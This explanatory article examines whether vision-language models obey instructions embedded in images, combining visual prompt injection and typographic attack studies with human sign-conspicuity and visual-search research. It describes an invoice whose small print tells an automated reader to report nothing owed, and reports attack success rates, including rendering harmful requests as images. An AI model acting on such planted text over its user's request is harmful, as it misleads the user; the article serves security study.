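# Visual salience and whether multimodal AI models follow instructions embedded in images

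## What happens when a model obeys text it finds in an image?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and responds with text or actions. People use VLMs to summarise scanned contracts, answer questions about photographs and operate websites from screenshots. Many of these images contain text, which the user usually wants the model to read. Sometimes the text includes a command, and the model follows it even though the user never gave it. Security researchers have begun to ask how much the text's appearance (its size, contrast, colour, position and surroundings) affects whether a model obeys it.

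A user might upload a scanned invoice and ask for the total. A line in small type at the foot of the page tells any automated reader to report that nothing is owed. A human clerk would probably read the line, find it odd and give the total anyway. A VLM may do the same, miss the line, or answer that nothing is owed. The line is an *embedded instruction*, which is text inside an image that tells the model to do something its user did not ask for. *Susceptibility* is how readily a model acts on embedded text that it should treat only as content.

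### From pixels to tokens

The model may receive a smaller scan than the one the user sent. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch, which measures 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. The page would need 2,145 "visual tokens", but models on the standard resolution tier take at most 1,568 per image, so the system shrinks it to 924 by 1,307 pixels. This makes every letter about 14% shorter, so six-point print that was roughly 11 pixels tall in the scan ends up a little over 9. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, warns that resizing can make text less legible, though Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 4,784 tokens and would not need to shrink this page.

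Image scaling rules vary by vendor and model. According to OpenAI's image documentation, GPT-6 Astra keeps a page like this at its original size by default, while GPT-4o, a 2024 model used in many of the experiments on embedded text, scales the shorter side down to 768 pixels, which makes the letters 29% shorter. So the same footnote can be readable for one model and illegible for another, and a model can't obey text it can't read.

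Next the system cuts the image into small squares, or patches. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) gives the dimensions for Meta's open model Muse Glimmer, released in October 2026. Each patch is 14 by 14 pixels. A vision encoder, a neural network with about 1.8 billion parameters, turns the patches into vectors (lists of numbers). The system then merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one image token covering 28 by 28 pixels, so a picture of 448 by 448 pixels becomes 1,024 patches and then 256 tokens. At that size, one token would cover perhaps half a dozen letters of the invoice's small print, along with parts of the lines above and below.

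A small adapter network then converts each image token into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words. In Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, these vectors go into the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token" (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). The language model attends to the image and the typed question together and writes its answer one token at a time.

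Models differ in how they feed an image into the language model. Gemma 4 has no separate vision encoder and projects the raw image patches directly into the language model. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compares this design with the usual one. Qwen3-VL has an encoder and also adds features from three of the encoder's levels to the first three layers of the language model. In all of these designs, the language model processes the image and the prompt together.

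For pixels to work like typed words, the model must be able to read them as well as receive them in a shared stream, and developers train it to read. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists 30 million in-house samples for text recognition, about 30 million synthetic ones in further languages, and several million PDFs and other documents. Other training teaches the same language model to carry out requests. When the typed question and the line on the invoice appear in the same context, their vectors alone don't determine which has authority. The model has to learn that in training, and a blanket rule against following text in images would be a poor choice because users do ask models to fill in a form according to the directions printed at the top.

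In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) hypothesize more specifically that a model may in effect read an image as text if the encoding of the pictured text is close to the encoding of the same text typed. They measured this distance with two embedding models separate from the VLMs they tested, and found that the VLMs complied more often when the distance was small. This fits the hypothesis, but it would also happen if clearer type both reduced the distance and increased compliance.

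### Labels, commands and requests to follow

Researchers use the terms "typographic attack" and "visual prompt injection" for at least three different events, and results about one are often weak evidence about the others.

The oldest kind of attack is the *typographic attack*, in which misleading text in an image changes what the model says the image shows, whether or not the text is an instruction. The name comes from work on CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that it was learning to read, and Goh, Olah and colleagues followed this up in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). In an example reported by The Decoder, CLIP classified an apple bearing a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod. OpenAI pointed out in its March 2021 announcement that the attack needs only pen and paper.

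VLMs built on CLIP-style encoders inherited part of the problem. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), the largest photographic test so far, used 1,162 pictures of objects, each with an unrelated word handwritten on a sticky note beside the object, such as a clock with a note reading "taxi". The model had to choose between the object and the word. For comparison, the researchers made a clean copy of each picture by covering the writing. With the writing visible, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 58.0% for LLaVA-1.6 13B, from 99.1% to 52.0% for Gemma 3 12B, from 99.3% to 91.1% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 99.5% to 96.8% for GPT-4o.

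Every LLaVA model in the test uses the same CLIP encoder. That encoder alone dropped to 33.9%, but the score was 58.0% with a 13-billion-parameter language model behind it and 84.9% with a 34-billion-parameter one. The larger system may also differ in its training, but it seems clear that much of the result depends on processing after the encoder. An earlier paper, *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), supports this with example pictures in which LLaVA could tell an object from the word printed over it and CLIP could not. CLIP also succeeded when the captions it chose from mentioned both the object and the writing. The encoder had kept both pieces of information, but the short captions had given CLIP no way to express that.

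The embedded text in these tests doesn't give the model an order, but in the invoice case it sets a task that competes with the user's. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, which *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) defines as hiding adversarial prompts in outside content, such as a webpage, that the model later processes. Direct injection places them in the prompt itself. The outside content can also be a physical object. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* describes how researchers have misdirected drones and driverless cars with signs.

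The usual measure is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of trials in which the embedded text has its intended effect on the model. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, asked models about the main object, a colour, a count or the largest item in a photograph. The photograph contained a printed instruction to answer with one fixed word instead, and only an exact match counted as success. When the word was a harmless apology, the ASR was 90% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 67% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 60% for GPT-4o and 0.3% for the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B. All of these models are now well behind the current ones.

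GPT-4o, which appears in both lists, lost fewer than three percentage points to misleading labels but followed the competing instruction in most trials. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different pictures and may have used different versions of the model, but a gap this wide is reason to doubt that a model that resists misleading labels will also resist commands. When Cheng and colleagues printed only the target word instead of the full instruction, it had little effect, whereas a single word misled many models in the sticky-note test. This is probably because the sticky-note test offered the written word as one of two possible answers. Cheng and colleagues' target word was an apology, which doesn't answer a question about what a photograph shows, so the model was unlikely to produce it without an instruction.

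*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) reports that agents built on VLMs routinely ignored plain text embedded in images and followed the user's instruction instead.

In the remaining situation the user asks the model to follow the text in the image. Balakrishnan and colleagues rendered 1,000 harmful requests as black type on a white background, submitted each with a neutral typed sentence asking the model to follow the image, and had GPT-4o judge whether the model complied. They also submitted the same requests as ordinary typed text. Here are the compliance rates, with the best-performing font size for the images:

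| Model | Typed text | Text in an image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% |

These figures are also called ASR, but they mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests and whether it still refuses when the request moves from typed text to an image. The user has authorised the text, and nothing else in the picture competes with it for attention. A model can score low because it read every word and declined. The figures therefore don't measure susceptibility in the sense of the invoice case, where the model should have treated the text as content. The experiment is still good evidence about rendering, since it holds the request constant and changes only the typography, but its percentages should not go in the same column as those for competing instructions.

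### Notice, read, obey

Some terms from the study of human vision help describe how the look of text contributes to its effect. *Salience* is how strongly an item stands out from its surroundings, apart from what it says. Road-sign researchers use the term *conspicuity* and distinguish attention conspicuity (how readily people notice a sign they were not looking for) from search conspicuity (how readily they find one they are looking for). *Legibility* is how accurately someone can read the characters after locating the text. People can overlook large grey letters on a busy poster even when the letters are legible, and they can notice a bright red label from too far away to read it.

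A simple chain keeps these apart:

P(obey) = P(notice) × P(read, given noticed) × P(obey, given read)

Salience bears mainly on noticing and legibility on reading. The last factor covers everything that decides whether a model acts on a command it has read: the wording, the user's own request, the model's training. Suppose a model notices the line on the invoice with probability 0.9, reads it correctly with probability 0.95 once noticed, and acts on it with probability 0.2 once read. Then

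P(obey) = 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.171

If the line were so prominent that the model never missed it, P(obey) would rise only to 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. Halving the last factor to 0.1 would cut it to about 0.086. These numbers are invented, and different ones would make salience matter more. For example, if the model noticed the line only one time in ten, P(obey) would be 0.019, and perfect noticing would multiply it by ten. How much salience matters therefore depends on how much text current models miss, which experiments would have to measure.

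An attack success rate (ASR) can't show whether a model failed to notice, read or obey an embedded instruction, because it gives only the product of the three factors. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues also asked the same models to output the instruction in the image. The smaller models usually reproduced it exactly, even though they almost never obeyed it during the main task. This suggests that their low ASR came from not obeying the instruction. But asking for a transcription prompts the model to look for text, so it tests search conspicuity, whereas a request for an invoice total doesn't mention small print. The models may therefore notice and read the instruction less reliably in the main task than their transcription scores suggest.

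The same study gives stronger evidence that the last factor can vary widely while the text's appearance stays the same. With size, opacity and position fixed, GPT-4o gave the demanded word in 60% of trials when it was an apology and in 0.5% when it was a word for self-harm. Legibility is unlikely to explain such a large gap between two short words in the same type. Adding a typed request to ignore the text in the image lowered GPT-4o's rate from 60% to 12%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only from 67% to 50%. The images were identical with and without the request, though the request may have changed how much of the text the models read as well as how they responded to it.

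The chain from noticing to reading to obeying is a bookkeeping device. Its arithmetic holds whenever a model cannot obey text without reading it or read text without noticing it, but it is not obvious that VLMs work in these stages. A driver may never look at a sign, but a vision encoder processes every patch of an image, so it has no clear equivalent of failing to look. A word might affect a model's answer even if the model could not transcribe it. Information about text may travel through a few specialised attention heads, the components that pass information between positions, without a separate noticing step.

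The factors may also not be independent. A bold banner across the top of the invoice would be easier to notice than a footnote, and a model might also treat it as more official because it has seen many documents in which the important directions are large and at the top. Salience would then raise both the first and last factors, and making the line more prominent could raise the result well above 0.19.

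## What makes people notice a sign and be able to read it?

*Traffic Control Device Conspicuity* (Inman, Balk and Perez, 2013), a report for the US Federal Highway Administration, divides a driver's use of a sign into detection, reading, understanding and action, following the road researcher M. G. Lay. The researchers asked 17 drivers about a "slippery when wet" sign they had just passed. Twelve could describe it, but only four of them gave its actual meaning. The other eight said things like "curvy road ahead", and a bigger or brighter sign would not have helped them because they had already seen it and misunderstood it.

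### Noticing a sign and finding one

In 1984 the Australian researchers Cole and Hughes published a field trial that distinguished noticing an object unprompted from noticing it while looking for it. They put up 35 discs along a 21.9-kilometre route near Melbourne. The white discs measured 30, 50 or 70 centimetres across, and the grey and black ones measured 50. The researchers asked one group of drivers, who did not know about the discs, to report anything that attracted their attention, and another group to report every traffic sign and disc they saw.

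According to Inman and colleagues, drivers who were only describing what caught their eye reported 20% of the discs, while drivers who were looking for discs reported 63%. Cole and Hughes called the first attention conspicuity and the second search conspicuity. Both groups passed the same discs on the same road, so the discs' appearance cannot explain the difference. Some of it may come from reporting, since a driver can see a plain disc and not think it worth mentioning. The 20% therefore probably underestimates how many discs the first group noticed.

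The discs' appearance and setting still mattered. Drivers in both groups reported more of the larger discs, and the discs they reported tended to be within 15° of the direction of travel and more than 50 metres ahead. Drivers looking for discs found about 80% of them in residential streets but about 40% in commercial areas. Cole and Hughes suspected that visual clutter caused the difference, though they could not rule out that heavier traffic left drivers less time to look around. Reviewing this work in *Assessment of Hazard Warning Signs used on New Zealand Roads*, Charlton and Baas (2006) add that clutter reduced attention conspicuity more than search conspicuity.

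The British transport research organisation TRL adds a third kind, "cognitive" conspicuity, which depends on how much an observer expects to see the object. TRL's *Can you see me?* says that unexpected objects are less likely to attract attention. This seems to conflict with another of Hughes and Cole's results, which Charlton and Baas also report: meaningless white discs attracted more attention than traffic signs of the same size. Both could be true, because people don't search for things they don't expect, but an object may still attract attention if it looks odd on a familiar roadside.

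### Which signs people detect, and where

Inman and colleagues measured detection by how far people could look away from a sign and still tell that it was there. They tested 13 licensed drivers on a black-on-white speed limit sign, a yellow pedestrian warning and the same warning in fluorescent yellow-green. Outdoors, each participant stood 26 metres from a real sign, pointed at it and slowly turned away until it disappeared from peripheral vision. In the laboratory, participants fixed their eyes on a cross on a wide curved screen, saw a road scene for a tenth of a second and pressed a key to say whether it contained the sign. The cross moved 3° further from the sign's location after four correct answers with a given background, and 3° closer after any error. The sign's detection angle was the angle around which this procedure settled, so a larger angle means a more conspicuous sign.

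Averaged over the three signs, the laboratory angle was 54° in front of a small wood, 51° on a suburban road, 39° in front of a car park and 29° on an urban road. Averaged over the four scenes, it was 50° for the fluorescent warning, 45° for the yellow one and 36° for the speed limit sign. The angle was much smaller for the speed limit sign than for the fluorescent one in the urban and car-park scenes, but the signs did not differ significantly in the other two. The equipment could not measure angles above 60°, and some participants reached that limit, so differences in the easier scenes may have been hidden. Inman and colleagues suggest that clutter affected the fluorescent sign less because its colour contrasted with all four backgrounds. It might have lost that advantage among objects of a similar yellow-green.

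The participants in this experiment knew which sign to look for, so the angles measure search conspicuity. Inman and colleagues expect that a sign must be much closer to drivers' line of sight for them to notice it when they are not looking for it.

An experiment published by the Federal Highway Administration (1982) compared how well a sign's surroundings and its brightness and contrast predict whether people recognise it. Participants saw 80 relatively complex night-time road scenes for three seconds each and reported vehicles, lane lines, bends and signs. The researchers used measurements of each scene to predict how often people recognised four signs: Stop, Pedestrian Crossing, Detour and Speed Zone Ahead. Seven measures of visual complexity predicted recognition better than brightness and contrast did for every sign except Speed Zone Ahead, and adding brightness and contrast to the complexity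 measures improved the predictions little. Making a sign brighter could still make up for a complex scene, but again not for Speed Zone Ahead, the only black-on-white sign. The researchers thought people might be confusing it with the many similar objects in night-time road scenes.

Sunjoto and Unwin (2017), in *Traffic signage conspicuity*, ranked the factors differently. They showed 24 people eight London street scenes, by day and by night, for 200 milliseconds each. The apparent size of a sign was most strongly related to how many people detected it. Luminance contrast accounted for 28% of the variation at night and 10% by day, and background complexity had no clear effect. But all eight scenes came from similar parts of central London, so complexity varied too little to explain much. The American researchers had ten times as many scenes and measured complexity in more detail. How important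 a factor appears depends partly on how widely the experimenter varies it, including in experiments on models.

### Looking, remembering and slowing down

In the road test in their 2013 report, Inman and colleagues had 26 people drive a 55-kilometre route in a car with an eye tracker. They asked 17 of the drivers about selected signs, roughly two seconds after the driver passed each one. They counted a driver as having looked at a sign if the driver's gaze rested on or very near it for at least a tenth of a second.

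Drivers correctly gave the speed limit about 80% of the time whether or not they had looked at the sign. But they identified about 80% of the warning signs they had looked at and 37% of those they hadn't. Across both types, they correctly identified 79% of the signs they had looked at and 56% of the others.

Drivers may have guessed the speed limits from the kind of road. The researchers tried to limit this by asking at places where the road looked much like the stretch just before it, but they could not rule it out. Drivers may instead have read the signs out of the corner of their eye. To test whether this was possible, the researchers showed 12 people road scenes for 0.15 seconds, with signs at various distances from the point where they were looking. Participants read speed limits with more than 80% accuracy at up to 9° from that point, but worded warnings only up to 3°. So drivers could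 have read many of the speed limit signs without a recorded look, although reading signs was the participants' only task in the laboratory and each block of trials used just five known messages.

People can also look at a sign without becoming aware of what it shows. In an earlier study by Luoma in Finland, 62% of drivers looked at a sign warning of a pedestrian crossing ahead, but only 8% could identify it seconds later.

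People may respond to a sign even if they can't recall it. Luoma found that drivers slowed by about 2 kilometres per hour at an animal warning whether or not they remembered it, but did not slow at the same place when there was no sign. Fischer, who posed as a hitchhiker to observe drivers, also saw many slow down for signs they could not recall 100 metres later. Charlton and Baas point out that, in results of this kind, the road itself may have prompted drivers to slow. Luoma's comparison with the same place without a sign makes that explanation less likely in his study.

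Asking drivers about signs also changed what they did. In the American road test, the nine of 26 drivers who were asked no questions along the way were about half as likely to look at the signs as the others. Asking a model to transcribe the text in an image may likewise change how it responds to that text.

The same test gives a simple estimate of what repeating a sign does. Drivers looked at a single speed limit sign with probability 0.25. If a second sign offers an independent chance of the same size, then

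P(at least one look) = 1 − (1 − 0.25)² ≈ 0.44

The observed figure for pairs of signs was 0.43, but the comparison involved only a few locations. Drivers were no better at giving the speed limit after two signs than after one, probably because they usually knew it already.

### Pop-out and search slopes

Road scenes differ in too many ways to show why one object stands out and another doesn't. Psychologists therefore use simple displays in which a person looks for one target among other items, called distractors. As the number of items grows, the time taken often follows a straight line:

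time = a + b × (number of items)

The number b is the *search slope*, in milliseconds per item. For a red dot among green ones it is close to zero, so people find the dot about as quickly among 40 items as among four, an effect called *pop-out*. Researchers commonly count a search as efficient if its slope is below about 10 milliseconds per item. Finding a T among Ls typically takes an extra 20 to 40 milliseconds per item, so going from four items to 40 adds between 0.7 and 1.4 seconds.

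The influential *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) proposes that the visual system registers basic features such as colour and orientation across the whole scene at once. A lone red dot produces the only "red" signal, so the viewer can tell it is there without searching. But the visual system registers these features separately, and the viewer has to attend to an object to combine them. To find a green horizontal bar among green vertical bars and red horizontal ones, the viewer must therefore check items one at a time.

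The theory predicts that search time rises twice as steeply with the number of items when the target is absent as when it is present. Suppose each check takes 50 milliseconds and the viewer stops on finding the target. With N items, the viewer makes (N + 1)/2 checks on average when the target is present and N checks when it is absent, so the slopes are 25 and 50 milliseconds per item.

An item doesn't necessarily pop out just because it differs from the items around it. *Gaze in Visual Search Is Guided More Efficiently by Positive Cues* notes that a Q among Os is often easier to find than an O among Qs. The Q has a stroke that the Os lack, while an O among Qs differs only by missing that stroke. The same paper describes parallel and one-by-one search as probably the extremes of a continuum.

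Jeremy Wolfe's *Guided Search* model accounts for the cases in between. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* illustrates it with a driver who has forgotten where they parked a red car and needs to check only the red cars. The model gives each item an activation, and attention goes to the items with the highest activation first. *Medium versus difficult visual search* describes how version 4.0 calculates it:

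activation = (weight × bottom-up signal) + (weight × top-down signal) + noise

The bottom-up signal adds up how much an item differs from every other item in the display, adjusted for the distance between them. The top-down signal depends on what the viewer is looking for. When the target is a green horizontal bar, every green item and every horizontal item gets some top-down activation, but only the target gets it for both features. The viewer can therefore find the target without checking every item, which the original feature-integration theory did not allow. Because of the noise, attention sometimes goes to the wrong item first.

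Guided Search can also help explain the trial near Melbourne. When Cole and Hughes told drivers to look for the discs, they raised the top-down signal without changing the discs' bottom-up signal.

Search slopes need some care in interpretation. A steep slope may mean that attention visits many distractors, or that it stays longer on each one. *Distractor Dwelling, Skipping, and Revisiting Determine Target Absent Performance* presents evidence that both contribute in difficult searches. So two displays with the same slope may be hard for different reasons. (Experimenters can show the same displays to multimodal models, although they then usually count errors instead of milliseconds.)

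### Computing a saliency map

Laurent Itti and Christof Koch turned the bottom-up part of this account into a program that takes an ordinary photograph and estimates which places stand out. It works in four steps:

1. The program separates the image into channels for intensity, colour (red against green and blue against yellow) and orientation (edges at four angles).
2. In each channel it compares every small region with the wider area around it. This is the *centre-surround difference*. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a patch of 0.9 on a background of 0.2 scores 0.7, and the same patch on a background of 0.85 scores 0.05. The program repeats the comparison at several sizes to pick up both small and large objects.
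3. It then strengthens maps that have one outstanding peak and weakens maps with many similar peaks. One red label on a white page keeps a high score, but 30 red labels largely cancel one another out.
4. Finally, it averages the three channels into a single *saliency map*.

If N stands for the adjustment in the third step, and I, C and O for the intensity, colour and orientation maps, the result is

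S = [N(I) + N(C) + N(O)] / 3

The model directs attention to the highest point on the map, then temporarily suppresses that point so that attention can move to the next highest. This is called inhibition of return.

Researchers can calculate a saliency map for any image, which gives them a numerical measure of salience that does not depend on what the text says. The map leaves out the viewer's task and expectations, which made a threefold difference near Melbourne. It also treats writing like any other visual pattern. A line of small print at the foot of a crowded invoice would score low because it looks much like the lines above it, even if it were the only line that contained an instruction.

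### When letters are large and clear enough to read

Once someone has found a sign, the size of its letters on the retina largely determines whether they can read it. The measure is *visual angle*. For a letter of height h at distance d,

θ = 2 × arctan(h / 2d)

A one-inch letter at 30 feet has h = 1 inch and d = 360 inches, which gives a visual angle of 0.159°, or about 9.5 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). A six-inch letter at 180 feet has the same visual angle. For text in a digital image, letter height in pixels is a similar measure.

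The US manual on traffic signs recommends one inch of letter height per 30 feet of reading distance. Inman and colleagues consider this enough for most drivers to read high-contrast letters within 3° of straight ahead. A person with 20/20 vision can read letters about 5 arcminutes tall on an eye chart. The recommended letters are almost twice that size, which leaves a margin for weaker eyesight, poor light and short glances. Road researchers often express legibility as legibility distance, which the Federal Highway Administration defines as the place on the approach to a sign where a driver can correctly read all its words.

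People could read speed limits further from their point of gaze than warnings, partly because the speed limits were larger. In that experiment, the numerals were about 40 arcminutes tall, while the letters on the warnings were about 15 because the researchers had accidentally made those signs too small. Speed limits are also shorter than phrases such as "uneven lanes".

Letters must also differ enough from their background. Sunjoto and Unwin use the common formula for luminance contrast,

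C = (L_t − L_b) / L_b

where L_t is the luminance of the target and L_b that of its background. Luminance is the amount of light coming from a surface, in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). The result depends on what counts as the target. In the outdoor test of Inman and colleagues, the white part of the speed limit sign measured 1,900 cd/m² and the trees beside it 366, so the sign had a contrast of about 4.2 with its surroundings. In front of the car park the figures were 2,910 and 899, for a contrast of about 2.2. These contrasts affect whether people notice the sign.

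The contrast that matters for reading is between the characters and the panel. In the laboratory version, the black characters measured 0.5 cd/m² and the white panel 7.8, so C was about −0.94, close to the limit of −1 for perfectly black print. This value is the same wherever the sign stands. Painting the wall behind the sign white would lower the sign's contrast with its surroundings but wouldn't change the contrast of its letters.

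Spacing matters because of *crowding*: nearby shapes make an object harder to identify even though it remains visible. Crowding is strongest away from the centre of gaze. Bouma's rule, a common rule of thumb, is that neighbours interfere if they are closer to the object than about half its distance from the point of gaze. For an object 9° from that point, neighbours within about 4.5° would interfere. Enlarging letters helps little if the distance between their centres stays the same.

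In a 1982 Finnish study, Karttunen and Hakkinen found that traffic signs were harder to identify in peripheral vision when other signs were placed directly above and below them, an effect known as crowding. Changing the background scene had no effect. In the reading experiment by Inman and colleagues, the background similarly made no significant difference for speed limits and only a small one for worded warnings. Clutter across a scene can therefore make a sign much harder to find while hardly affecting how well people read it, but other signs close to it can make it harder to read.

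### Conspicuous but illegible, legible but unnoticed

Salience depends on both an item and its surroundings. The National Academies' *Conspicuity of Diamond Warning Signs Under Nighttime Conditions*, a guideline for road designers, lists 12 properties that help a sign attract attention. Only two, its brightness and the contrast between its parts, describe the sign alone. The other ten compare the sign with its surroundings or describe only the surroundings, such as the number and variety of competing objects. An experimenter who reports only that some text was red and 40 pixels tall has therefore not shown how salient it was. That text might be hard to find among other red labels, and six-point grey type could be the first thing people notice in the middle of an empty page.

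People can notice a sign without being able to read it. In the laboratory, they could detect the speed limit sign at an average of 36° from their point of gaze but read it reliably only to about 9°. A sign with large, sharp numerals can also go unnoticed in front of parked cars and shopfronts. Enlarging text usually makes it both more conspicuous and more legible, so an experiment that varies only size cannot separate the two effects. A coloured border mainly affects whether people notice a sign, while blurring the letters mainly affects whether they can read it.

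## Do multimodal models see text pop out as people do?

In tests with simple shapes and letters, several vision-language models find a uniquely coloured object about as reliably in a crowded display as in a sparse one. This is the closest models come to pop-out. When the target differs from its neighbours only in a combination of features, people become slower as objects are added, and many models become less accurate. But in almost all of these experiments the researchers told the model what to look for, which doesn't happen with embedded instructions.

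### One feature or two

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on images with 4 to 50 distractors. Half the images also contained a target. In the easy version, the target was a green circle among red circles, and all four models were right every time, however many circles there were. In the hard version, it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number of objects increased.

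Campbell and colleagues attribute this to the *binding problem*, the difficulty of keeping track of which features belong to which object. A model that registers only which features occur somewhere in the image can still do the easy version, because green occurs only when the target is there. In the hard version, every image contains something green and something L-shaped, so the model has to detect whether any single object is both. People make similar mistakes when they have to hurry, such as reporting a red square after seeing a green square and a red circle.

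Size can also produce pop-out, but only if the difference is large enough. Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, asked models which quarter of an image contained a circle larger than the others, of which there were up to 49. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4o was right 83% of the time when the target had a radius of 30 pixels, and adding circles made no reliable difference. It was right 72% of the time with a radius of 25 pixels and 43% with 22.5 pixels, and at both sizes it did worse when there were more circles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did better with larger targets, but at every target size its accuracy fell as circles were added. Llama 3.2 90B did poorly throughout.

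The same researchers asked the models to find a 2 among 5s or a 5 among 2s, with up to 99 distractors. GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when the target had its own colour, and its accuracy again did not fall as distractors were added, but it did fall when all the digits were the same colour. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 100 examples of the same-colour search substantially improved its accuracy, even on displays with more digits than any in the training set. The results therefore depend on how a model was trained and may not hold for the next version.

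*Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of models with people. The researchers showed 1,250 people and three small Google models (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 3 27B) the same displays of 4 to 256 objects, and asked whether a solid yellow square or cube was present. They ran the models in August 2025 without step-by-step reasoning. When every other object was blue, the models made errors in fewer than 5% of trials at every display size. When the target shared its colour with some objects and its shape with others, the error rate reached 40 to 50% in the largest and most varied displays, which is close to guessing.

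Across 18 kinds of display, the models' error rates had a rank correlation of 0.82 with people's error rates and 0.91 with people's response times. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (Budny, Ghods and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that human response times predict where models fail. These correlations could arise without a shared mechanism, because a target that resembles its distractors is harder for any observer to find.

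In one display of 128 objects, the yellow square was among 64 yellow circles and 63 blue squares. In another, the distractors included 42 blue circles and only 42 yellow circles. The second display was easier for people but harder for the models, which suggests that the mechanisms do differ. People probably ignored everything blue, so they had fewer yellow objects to check. The models had only a single pass through the image, so they couldn't filter it by colour and then look again.

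### Tokens instead of milliseconds

Psychologists infer how people search mainly from response times, but a single pass through a model has no equivalent. Most researchers therefore measure the model's accuracy, as psychologists do when they show people a display only briefly. Accuracy can be hard to interpret, though. A model that is always right may have found the target at once or after long reasoning, and a model that scores 50% on a yes-or-no question may be unable to see the target or may give the same answer every time.

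Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, counted reasoning tokens instead. These make up the intermediate text that some models generate before they answer. The target was a red T, either among black Ts or among red Ls and black Ts, in displays of 4, 8, 16 or 32 letters. All the models were perfect when only the target was red. Here are the results for the second kind of display:

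| Model | Accuracy with 32 letters | Extra reasoning tokens per added letter, target present |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | does not reason first |
| o4-mini | 54% | no reliable trend |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | reasoning off |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning | 98% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 5.0 |

GPT-5.5 used 5.0 more tokens for each added letter, or about 140 more for 32 letters than for 4. When only the target was red, no model used more than about half a token extra per letter. Psychologists find the same contrast between flat and rising slopes in people. The table also shows that the collapse Campbell and colleagues saw in 2024 had largely disappeared from the strongest models by June 2026, at least in displays of this size.

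Most of the extra tokens seem to come from the search itself rather than the difficulty of reading small letters. To check, Wick blurred the letters and kept the layouts the same. GPT-5.5's token count rose only at the strongest blur, and sharp letters took at least as many tokens as slightly blurred ones.

Token counts can also be a misleading measure of search difficulty, because some models determine whether to reason before answering. In a search for a black T among black Ls, GPT-5.5 used about 80 tokens with 4 letters and 422 with 32 when there was no T. Opus 4.8 used three or four tokens regardless of the number of letters and made no errors. Its low token count shows that it wrote out no reasoning, but not that the search was easy. A model may also write more about a busier image without searching any harder.

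A more serious problem for embedded text is that a model can be distracted without generating more tokens. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that visual distractors lowered accuracy without lengthening the reasoning, whereas typed distractors did lengthen it. A line of small print could therefore change a model's answer without changing the token count.

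Wick also reports that the models reverse a human pattern. People's response times rise more per item when the target is absent (25.7 milliseconds) than when it is present (9.2), whereas GPT-5.5's token use rose less when the target was absent (2.9 tokens per item) than when it was present (5.0). But GPT-5.5 followed the human pattern when searching for a black T among black Ls, using 12.5 extra tokens per letter when the target was absent and 3.8 when it was present. The reversal may therefore depend on the colours in the first display rather than being a general feature of how models search.

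### Default answers

The small Google models often seemed to default to one answer when a display was difficult. With 256 objects, in the simplest search that required combining colour and shape, they were wrong in at most 9% of trials with a target and more than 50% of trials without one. In the hardest three-dimensional search, they missed up to 79% of targets but almost never reported one that wasn't there. People were slower but more accurate when the target was absent, as expected if they kept looking before giving up.

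An average error rate hides this. If a model misses 79% of targets and never raises a false alarm, and half of the images contain a target, then

error rate = (0.79 + 0) / 2 ≈ 0.40

A model with that result would be answering "absent" in about 90% of all trials, even though it seems to find the target fairly often. Asking a model whether an image contains an instruction raises the same problem, so the test also needs matching images without an instruction.

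### No eye movements

People read well only near the point where they are looking, but a model has no such point. Its patches usually cover the image evenly, so letters of the same height are equally sharp wherever they appear. Shrinking the image removes detail throughout. In the study by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, people did best with targets near the centre of the screen and worst with targets on the left, while the models' errors hardly varied with position.

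Position can still affect which of two things a model reports. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) placed pictures of two different objects next to each other and asked which option best described the image. Gemma 4 12B named the object on the left 72% of the time. When one object was above the other, it named the upper one 69% of the time, while InternVL3.5-8B named the lower one 65% of the time. People were close to 50% in both layouts. A designer could not predict these biases from research on where drivers look, and they differ between models.

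Researchers can extract a model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly it draws on each part of an image. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) compared the weights of small captioning models, trained for the study, with the eye movements of 49 people viewing 200 photographs. Models with a Transformer decoder, the kind of network behind today's language models, reached 47 to 74% of the agreement between one person and another, even though the researchers used whichever of 32 attention heads matched people best. Attention maps therefore give only a rough idea of where people would look, and they may miss information that reaches the answer through other heads.

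### Text that people can read and models can't

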